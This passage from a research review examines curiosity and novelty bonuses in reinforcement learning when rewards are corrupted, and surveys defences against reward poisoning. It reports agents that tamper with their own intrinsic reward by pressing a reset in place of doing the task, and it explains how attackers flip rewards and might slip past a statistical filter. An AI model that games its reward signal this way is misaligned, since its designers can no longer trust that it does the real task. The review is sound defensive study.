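The agents that failed hadn't exactly learned to tamper, either. Their choices among the seven actions stayed almost random. Random choice would press the reset on 14 per cent of steps, and the agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent at the slower growth rate and 19 to 27 per cent at the faster one. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in about one in six. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 DoorKey layouts, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum intrinsic reward and almost no task reward.

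Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and gives it most of the available satisfaction. After that, the agent uses the signal mainly to learn when to press. Each press also brings an immediate reward, whereas the agent rarely reaches the goal, so the many small rewards may outweigh the occasional large one when PPO normalises a batch. The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, usually early, but of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also failed with it off. Agents trained on the task reward alone failed in that setting too, so those runs don't show how much normalisation matters.

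The formula suggests another cause, which is that the reset would remove most of the guidance that made the signal useful. Without the reset, the signal rewards the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps towards the goal. Just after a press, little need is left to relieve. Ten steps later, at the slower growth rate, the need to pick things up is only 0.0625, so the reward for taking the key is about 0.004 instead of 0.25.

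### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a cost for each press, using DoorKey with the slower growth rate and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, eight presses subtract more than the intrinsic reward can add in an episode. Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the task with this penalty, and was surprised that more did. Seven of the agents solved it while still pressing at least once per episode on average, but they learned more slowly than agents without a reset.

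In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.01, just below this threshold, most of the agents still failed. A designer can use this remedy only after identifying the tampering action, which would be much harder for an agent that can run arbitrary code or edit files.

### What the experiment says about novelty bonuses

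Metoyer did not test RND, and notes in the limitations section that other intrinsic rewards might behave differently, such as a novelty bonus whose memory the agent can reset. The results also come from only two small tasks and one learning algorithm. They still weaken a general argument that a designer might make for curiosity, that a signal is safe if exploiting it yields less reward than doing the task. In Metoyer's experiments, the learner failed even though the exploit yielded less than half as much reward as the task.

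RND lacks even this limit. Suppose an agent could reset its predictor to its starting weights, so that familiar rooms earned the same bonus as new ones. In the earlier example, the bonus for a room fell from 0.41 to 0.02 as the predictor trained. An agent that restored the bonus to 0.41 on every second step would collect a discounted total of about 20 with a discount factor of 0.99, before any rescaling of the bonus. The reward for solving DoorKey is at most 1. At a bonus weight of 1, the best policy would be to keep resetting the predictor and ignore the task. Most RND agents cannot reset their predictors, so tampering with observations is probably the more realistic danger.

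One of Metoyer's comparisons supports the idea that uncapped rewards are easier to exploit. With normalisation off and no reset, none of the agents with the satisfaction signal learned to drop and pick up the key repeatedly. When Metoyer replaced the signal with a fixed reward for each such event, all 20 agents did so, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. A novelty bonus is between the two, since it has no fixed total but usually shrinks when the agent repeats itself.

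Metoyer also compared the need to explore, on its own, with the count-based novelty bonus $1/\sqrt{N}$, with counts reset each episode. Neither agent could tamper with its signal. In DoorKey, the agent with the novelty bonus solved the task in 17 of 20 runs, compared with 11 for the need to explore at a very slow growth rate of 1/640 and none at 1/160. On a larger grid that the agents hadn't trained on, the figures were 8, 6 and 0, and the difference between 8 and 6 could easily be due to chance. Metoyer concludes that the full satisfaction signal had helped mainly because it rewarded the key and the door, which the designer had chosen by hand. The comparison favours novelty as a way to explore when rewards are uncorrupted, but it doesn't measure how well either signal works once an agent can tamper with it.

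## What must be added to novelty to make learning robust

A novelty bonus sends an agent to unfamiliar places but contains no information about whether the rewards there are true. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a defence must get this information from an extra assumption. The methods below differ mainly in what they assume. Some require exploration, while others don't use it.

### Bonuses that allow for false data

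The bonus in a UCB method covers the random error in an average. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) enlarges it to cover corrupted data too. The agent trains in episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. An adversary corrupts $C$ episodes and can change both the rewards and how actions lead to new states in them. The agent doesn't know $C$ or which episodes are corrupted. They may all come at the start, which does lasting damage to ordinary methods that rely on those episodes for exploration.

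Without constants and logarithms, the bonus for an action that the agent has taken $N$ times in a given state is

$$b \approx \frac{H}{\sqrt N} + \frac{C H^2}{N}$$

with a cap at $H$. The first term is the usual one, and the second allows for $C$ corrupt episodes in the average. Take $H = 1$ and $C = 20$. After 4 visits the terms are 0.5 and 5, so the bonus is at its cap of 1, which is reasonable because all four visits could have been false. After 100 visits the terms are 0.1 and 0.2, and after 10,000 they are 0.01 and 0.002.

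This leaves a smaller bonus after many visits than raising the bonus weight would. An ordinary bonus of $\beta/\sqrt N$ with $\beta = 3$ would also give 0.3 after 100 visits, but after 10,000 it would give 0.03, compared with 0.012 here. The extra term shrinks faster because a fixed number of false episodes matters less as uncorrupted ones accumulate.

Since $C$ is unknown, the algorithm runs several learners side by side, each able to tolerate twice as many corrupt episodes as the one before. Learner $\ell$ keeps roughly one episode in $2^\ell$ for its own data. If 100 episodes are corrupt, learner 7 receives fewer than one of them on average. The more tolerant learners have less data and learn slowly, so the algorithm uses them to rule out bad actions for the faster ones.

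A learner adds the bonus to its estimate of each action's value to get an upper value, and subtracts it to get a lower one. It rules out any action whose upper value is below another action's lower value. If action A has an estimate of 0.6 with a bonus of 0.1, its value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Action B, at 0.3 with the same bonus, can't be worth more than 0.4, so the learner drops it. Action C, also at 0.3 but with a bonus of 0.5, could be worth 0.8 and stays available. The faster learners then choose the remaining action with the highest upper value.

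With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in all, Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most about

$$(C+1)\left(\sqrt{SAT} + AS(C+S)\right)$$

times a power of $H$ and some logarithms. If $C$ stays fixed, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But corruption multiplies the bound, so nine corrupt episodes make it at least ten times as large. Once $C$ is around $\sqrt T$, the bound grows as fast as training does and guarantees nothing. For a million steps, that is about 1,000 episodes at most. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound in which corruption only adds to the regret, although Lykouris and colleagues note that the method is computationally inefficient.

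Xu, Zeng and Singh's proposal for neural-network learners follows the same idea. RND would need something extra, because its error isn't a visit count. The distributional version by Yang and colleagues estimates $1/n$, so a designer could multiply that estimate by an assumed amount of corruption and add the result to the bonus. This combination is an inference from the two formulas, and it might work badly because the estimate is noisiest at small $n$, where the corruption term matters most.

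### Filtering out suspicious episodes

An attacker who corrupts a fixed share of all episodes, however small, eventually exceeds the limit of about $\sqrt T$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*. In a share $\varepsilon$ of episodes, their adversary can change any reward and any next state arbitrarily after seeing the agent's action.

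No method can fully overcome such an adversary. For every algorithm there is a task on which it falls short of the best policy's value by more than $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ with probability at least 1/4. The highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so corrupting 1 per cent of episodes can leave the algorithm short by half a per cent of the maximum. Like the earlier two-world example, the proof uses two tasks that the adversary can make look alike.

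Filtered policy gradient starts from natural policy gradient, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by regression and makes actions with high estimates more likely. The filtered version measures how each episode would change the regression's fit and finds the direction in which these effects vary most. If they vary too much, it discards the episodes with the largest effects in that direction and fits the regression again. A plain average shows why this helps. If 99 episodes each return 10 and a false one returns −1,000, the average is −0.1. The false episode is about a hundred times as far from that average as any other, so the filter would remove it and leave an average of 10.

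The guarantees depend on how large the false rewards can be. If they stay between 0 and 1, the gap between the learned policy and the best policy shrinks with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, even without the filter. With the filter, false rewards can be any size, and the gap shrinks with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Neither result requires the designer to know $\varepsilon$, but both assume that the value estimates are linear in known features and that the agent can start episodes from a range of states covering those the best policy visits.

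Without such starting states the agent has to explore, so the paper also analyses a version with a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for going in directions in feature space that its earlier policies haven't covered well. The guarantee for this version is much weaker. The guaranteed gap shrinks only with $\varepsilon^{1/7}$ and grows with the square of the number of features, and the guarantee requires bounded false rewards and a known $\varepsilon$. To halve the guaranteed gap, the share of corrupt episodes has to fall by a factor of 4 for the plain algorithm, 16 for the filtered one and 128 for the one with the bonus. These are upper limits on the loss, so they don't prove that a bonus makes learning less robust, but they give a designer no reason to expect the bonus to provide the robustness.

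Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the filter on six simulated-robot tasks by adding it to TRPO, a related algorithm. None of the agents had a novelty bonus. In 1 per cent of episodes, the attacker flipped the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by $\delta$, using whichever value of $\delta$ up to 64 did the most damage. Over three runs per setting, ordinary TRPO failed completely on every task, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO did without an attack.

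The multiplier matters because, on average, the agent receives $0.99 - 0.01\delta$ times the true reward. At $\delta = 4$ this is 0.95, and ordinary TRPO still learned the hardest task, Humanoid. At $\delta = 100$ it is −0.01, so good behaviour earns slightly less reward than bad. In a demonstration at this value, the ordinary agent learned to make a two-legged robot run backwards, while the filtered agent learned to make it run forwards. Large false rewards were also the easiest for the filter to detect.

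### Correcting rewards instead of discarding them

If the designer knows how often the reward channel makes each kind of mistake, the agent can correct for the errors on average. Suppose true rewards are 0 or 1 and the channel reports the wrong value 20 per cent of the time. The agent can count each reported 1 as 4/3 and each reported 0 as −1/3. The average is then 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0 when the true reward is 0.

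Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, remove the need to know the error rates. They divide the range of rewards into intervals of width $\ell$ and train a network, the critic, to predict how often the channel reports each interval after a given state, action and next state. The agent then learns from a corrected reward:

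$$\hat r = \tilde r + \ell\,(\hat y - \tilde y)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reported reward, $\tilde y$ is the number of its interval, and $\hat y$ is the interval that the critic rates most likely.

The correction therefore works only where the true interval is reported more often than any other. If a reward of 10 is reported as −10 on 40 per cent of visits, the average is 2 but the most common report is still 10. At 60 per cent, the critic would learn −10. When errors are spread over many intervals, the correction can work even if most reports are false. If 70 per cent of reports are false and spread evenly over nine wrong intervals, each wrong interval gets about 8 per cent of the reports and the true one gets 30 per cent.

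Chen, Zhu and Perrault tested 48 combinations of robot task, number of intervals and error rate, with 10 to 70 per cent of rewards misreported at random. Their method scored best, or within 5 per cent of the best, in 44 of them, while the strongest earlier method did so in 11. A version that worked out the intervals during training did equally well, and it performed about as well as PPO alone when rewards were uncorrupted.

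The usual training loss handled rare rewards poorly. The critic tended to assign unfamiliar cases to the most common interval so far, so its predictions missed the first improvements in behaviour. A loss that puts more weight on errors further from the correct interval raised the average score on HalfCheetah from 852 to 2,127.

Rare rewards are an even bigger problem for methods that discard outliers. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, describe a simple filter for an agent that controls a radio transmitter and a reflecting surface. The attacker flips the sign of the reward whenever the agent has been doing well. The defence clips each reward to between −2 and 2, then accepts it only if

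$$|\hat r_t - \vartheta| \le \chi\,\upsilon$$

where $\vartheta$ and $\upsilon$ are the mean and standard deviation of recently accepted rewards and $\chi$ is a limit such as 2. The first ten rewards must be honest, because they set the starting values. Over ten runs, the filter kept the average data rate higher and steadier under attack. Tightening the limit to one standard deviation did not harm learning.

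This radio agent gets an informative reward at every step. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the first ten rewards would almost certainly all be 0, so their mean and standard deviation would also be 0. As written, the rule would then reject every nonzero reward, including the one for picking up a key. Designers use curiosity bonuses for games like this, so such a filter would be hard to combine with them. An attacker could probably also get past the filter gradually. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a limit of 2 standard deviations accepts a false reward of 0.65, and each accepted reward then shifts the mean.

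### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Banihashem and colleagues assume that they know how the attacker works. The attacker has an unlimited budget, but changes the rewards only as much as it must to make a target policy look better than every alternative by at least some margin. This leaves a pattern, so the agent can work backwards from the poisoned rewards to the true rewards that could have produced them. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those possibilities.

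The method is easy to follow with two options, left with a true reward of 1 and right with 10. The attacker wants left to look better by a margin of 1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, raises left by 5 and lowers right by 5, so the agent sees 6 and 5. An agent that knows the attacker's method and margin can infer that the true rewards are $6-\alpha$ for left and $5+\alpha$ for right, for some unknown $\alpha$ of 0 or more. If it goes right with probability $p$, its expected true reward is

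$$(1-p)(6-\alpha) + p(5+\alpha) = 6 - p + \alpha(2p-1)$$

When $p$ is below one half, a large $\alpha$ can make the agent's reward arbitrarily low. When $p$ is exactly one half, the reward doesn't depend on $\alpha$, and the agent earns 5.5 per step whatever the true reward is. When $p$ is above one half, the worst case is lower than 5.5. The defended agent therefore chooses between the two actions with equal probability and earns 5.5 per step, while an undefended agent goes left and earns 1.

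In general, the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score on the poisoned rewards. In a four-state task, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defended policy 0.03, and the best possible policy 0.34.

The designer has to guess an upper limit for the margin. If the guess is below the attacker's real margin, the method treats the rewards as uncorrupted and returns the policy the attacker wanted. If the guess is too high and nobody has attacked, the agent may hedge needlessly. For example, with uncorrupted rewards of 6 and 5, choosing at random would lose an average of 0.5 per step.

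The agent does not explore in this setting, because it receives the whole poisoned reward table at once. An agent that had to learn the table would need many visits to estimate it precisely enough, since the defence identifies the altered actions by margins that match almost exactly. In the experiments, adding random noise after the attack made the defence less effective. Curiosity might help the agent collect enough data, but the protection would still come from knowing the attacker's method.

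In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the attacker adjust its margin over $T$ rounds while the defender adjusts its guess of that margin. The gap between the defender's total loss and that of the best fixed guess grows only as about $\sqrt T$. The defender can learn because it sees its policy's true score after every round, which an agent with a poisoned reward channel usually can't. Nika et al. also prove that defences which ignore the attacker's method or the poisoned rewards can keep losing at a constant rate.

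### Training against attackers

A designer may have plenty of clean practice tasks even if the agent will later face corrupted ones. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, use such tasks to train a transformer, the type of network behind language models. In a new task, the transformer reads the history of actions and rewards and chooses the next action without changing its weights. An attacker can therefore mislead it by corrupting that history.

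During training, 200 tasks run in parallel, each with its own attacker that learns to reduce the agent's true reward. The agent sees the poisoned history but trains to predict the truly best action, which an oracle supplies. The table shows average regret (lower is better) over 500 steps on tasks with five options, where attackers could corrupt 40 per cent of the rewards. Thompson sampling explores by acting on a random draw from its beliefs about each option.

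| Learner | Attacker trained against that learner | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB that ignores extreme rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

UCB's regret rose from 16.0 to 88.1, even though its bonus for neglected options keeps growing. Adversarial training worked much better against learned attackers but had no advantage against random changes. Sasnauskas and colleagues think adversarial training helps partly because the agent knows what the tasks are like. Every option's true average lay between 0 and 1, so the agent can learn to discount histories that don't fit that range.

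The protection covers mainly the kinds of attack used in training. The transformer trained against fixed attackers had its regret rise to 88.1 when the attacker could adapt to what the agent did. Training against adaptive attackers cut this to 37.1, but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. The protection also depends on how accurate the oracle is. When 30 per cent of its answers were the second-best option, regret under the fixed attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

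The transformer has no explicit novelty bonus. It learns when to explore from the practice tasks, and it learns from the oracle's answers how poisoned histories relate to true rewards, information that RND lacks.

### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu and colleagues, whose test of a faulty reward model appeared earlier, reverse the usual role of curiosity. Their method, which they call caution, gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ the score

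$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $T$ a fixed target network, $P_\theta$ the predictor and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Apart from the minus sign, this has the same form as a task reward plus an RND bonus.

The target consists of the early layers of the reward model. The predictor trains on the language model's answers to a separate set of school maths questions, which nobody needs to mark, and then stays fixed. In one example, a long, wrong answer fell from near the top of 1,000 candidates to 996th, while a short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first.

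The next table shows accuracy when the method chose from 512 answers. The predictor had trained only on school maths.

| Questions | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed hard reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. The penalty can limit the damage from a bad reward model, but how strong the penalty should be depends on how bad the model is, which a designer may not know.

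All this depends on prediction error being high for unfamiliar inputs, and researchers disagree about how well RND meets this condition. Yu and colleagues cite negative results from Rezaeifar and colleagues (2022) and some positive ones from Ciosek and colleagues (2019) and Nikulin and colleagues (2023), and place their own results on the positive side. But the reward model's features worked better than RND's random target even when the penalty was the only criterion, with 79.8 per cent accuracy on school maths against 72.9 per cent. The result therefore supports prediction error as a signal more than it supports RND itself.

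The larger predictors matched the target most closely but gave lower final accuracies, 78.4 to 80.2 per cent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictors also matching the target on unfamiliar answers, the same overgeneralisation that can weaken an RND bonus.

### When to add and when to subtract

An agent might estimate a reward of 5 for a familiar option and 4 for an unfamiliar one, with a prediction error of 2 for the unfamiliar one. Adding the error raises the unfamiliar option to 6, so the agent tries it, while subtracting the error lowers it to 2, so the agent stays with the familiar one. Which is better depends on whether the agent learns the true reward after choosing. If the unfamiliar option is really worth 1 and the agent then receives an accurate reward, it loses 4 once. If the option is worth 8, the agent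 gains 3 on every later step. But a system that picks one answer and gets no feedback, as in the maths experiment, can't correct a bad choice.

A bonus is therefore suitable when trying something does little harm and the resulting reward is reliable. A penalty is better when the choice is final, or when the reward signal is reliable only on familiar cases. A bonus also helps correct underestimates, while a penalty helps correct overestimates. In the earlier example, where one false reward made right look worth −10, a penalty would make lock-in worse. If a faulty grader overrates strange answers, a bonus adds to the error.

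A novelty penalty offers little protection once the agent has trained on the false rewards for long enough. After the racing boat had circled the lagoon thousands of times, the lagoon would be the most familiar place on the course, and a predictor trained during those laps would give it almost no penalty. In the maths experiment, the predictor learned from typical answers rather than from those the reward model had selected. A designer using caution during reinforcement learning would presumably also have to train the predictor beforehand, on behaviour known to be acceptable.

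An agent can add the bonus for one purpose and subtract it for another. The algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues adds it when deciding what to try and subtracts it when deciding what it can safely rule out. Similarly, a curious agent could explore with a bonus and its designer could choose the final policy with a penalty, but this would still need some reliable source of reward.

| Method | Main assumption | Corruption it handles | Role for novelty |
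|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged confidence bonuses | The number of corrupt episodes is well below the square root of the number of steps | Any change to rewards in [0, 1] or to transitions in those episodes | Essential, but the bonus must also allow for false data |
| Filtered policy gradient | Linear values and starting states that cover the best policy's route | False rewards of any size in a small share of episodes | None in the filtered method; a related version with a bonus has a weaker guarantee |
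| Distributional reward critic | The true reward's interval is the most common report | Random misreporting | Could supply more varied data |
| Statistical filter | An honest warm-up, after which false rewards look unusual | Sudden, large changes | May conflict, since rewards in new places can also look unusual |
| Worst-case planning | A known attack method and an upper limit on its margin | Minimal changes that impose a target policy | None, unless the agent must first learn the reported rewards |
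| Adversarial training | Clean practice tasks with known best actions | Attacks similar to those in training | The agent learns when to explore from practice |
| Caution | The reward model is more reliable on familiar answers | Overrated unfamiliar answers | Reversed: novelty lowers the score |
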